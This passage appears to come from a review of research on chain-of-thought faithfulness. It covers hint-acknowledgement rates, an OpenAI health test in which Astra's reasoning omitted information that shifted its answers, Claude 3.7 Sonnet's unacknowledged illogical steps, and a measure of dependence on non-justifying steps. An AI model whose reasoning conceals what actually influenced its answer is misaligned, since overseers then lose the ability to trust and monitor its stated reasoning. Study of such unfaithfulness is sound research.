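In total, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in about 88% of cases, and the final reply did so in about 33%. For these models, the reasoning was therefore a much better guide to what had influenced the answer than the final reply was. The rates varied a lot between models and between types of hint. Acknowledgement is also a low standard, since a model can mention a hint without describing how much it mattered.

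The text before a model's answer isn't always the better guide to what influenced that answer. In "Patient Opinion", one of OpenAI's health tests, added information changed Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a rationale that seemed independent of that information. Astra's final replies, however, cited the information more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did.

OpenAI notes that the effect in this test was a shift in how often the model gave each answer, which makes individual cases hard to judge. Suppose a model recommends a treatment in 50 of 100 runs without the added information and in 70 with it. The information accounts for at least 20 of the 70 recommendations, but we can't tell which. In the rest, a rationale that leaves the information out may be accurate.

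*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to hint tests more generally, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. In cases that a hint test classified as unfaithful, it replaces the whole chain of thought with a single "..." and counts the chain as faithful if the answer changes. This is a fair point about influence, because a chain can help determine an answer while omitting another cause. But someone who wants to know why the model gave that answer still needs to know the omitted cause. The test also has the weakness that *Why2Speak* found, since the answer may change only because "..." is a strange replacement for the model's reasoning.

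### Whether the steps depend on each other as written

Even when the answer depends on the text as a whole, the individual steps may not work as they appear to. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examined model solutions that contained a plainly illogical, unacknowledged step. Human reviewers confirmed 13 such cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When given these solutions in a separate session, the model found an illogical step in all 13.

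This suggests that the model could recognise the faults, and that it had not reached its answers through the faulty steps. The model flagged all 13 solutions with these faults, but the evidence is weaker because it also flagged 40 of the 56 other solutions. At that rate, it would flag all 13 by chance about 1% of the time. Less capable models often missed their own errors, and Qwen 72B found them in only 3 of 10 cases.

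Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, measure the mismatch between steps directly. They first work out which earlier steps are needed to justify each later one. They then measure how much the model's predictions for each step depend on the earlier steps, and divide this dependence into a part that comes from the justifying steps and a part that comes from elsewhere in the chain. The unfaithful share is

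dependence on other steps / total dependence on earlier steps

Suppose a solution contains the steps "the train covers 60 km in an hour", "a ticket costs £12" and "so it covers 120 km in two hours". Only the first step justifies the third. If the first step supplies 3 bits of information about the third and the second supplies 1 more bit, the unfaithful share for the third step is 1/4.

On mathematics and questions that require several facts, the unfaithful share of the final answer was higher when the model was less certain. This share was only weakly and inconsistently related to correctness, so a right answer is not a sign that the model used its steps as written. Liu and colleagues also found that further training could make the model's dependence on its steps match the text better without reducing accuracy.

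Their measure covers only dependence on the written steps. If a model ignored the chain and computed the answer directly from the question, the chain would supply no information about the answer, and the answer would not add to the unfaithful share. To detect this, a tester would still have to cut or change the text and see whether the answer stays the same.
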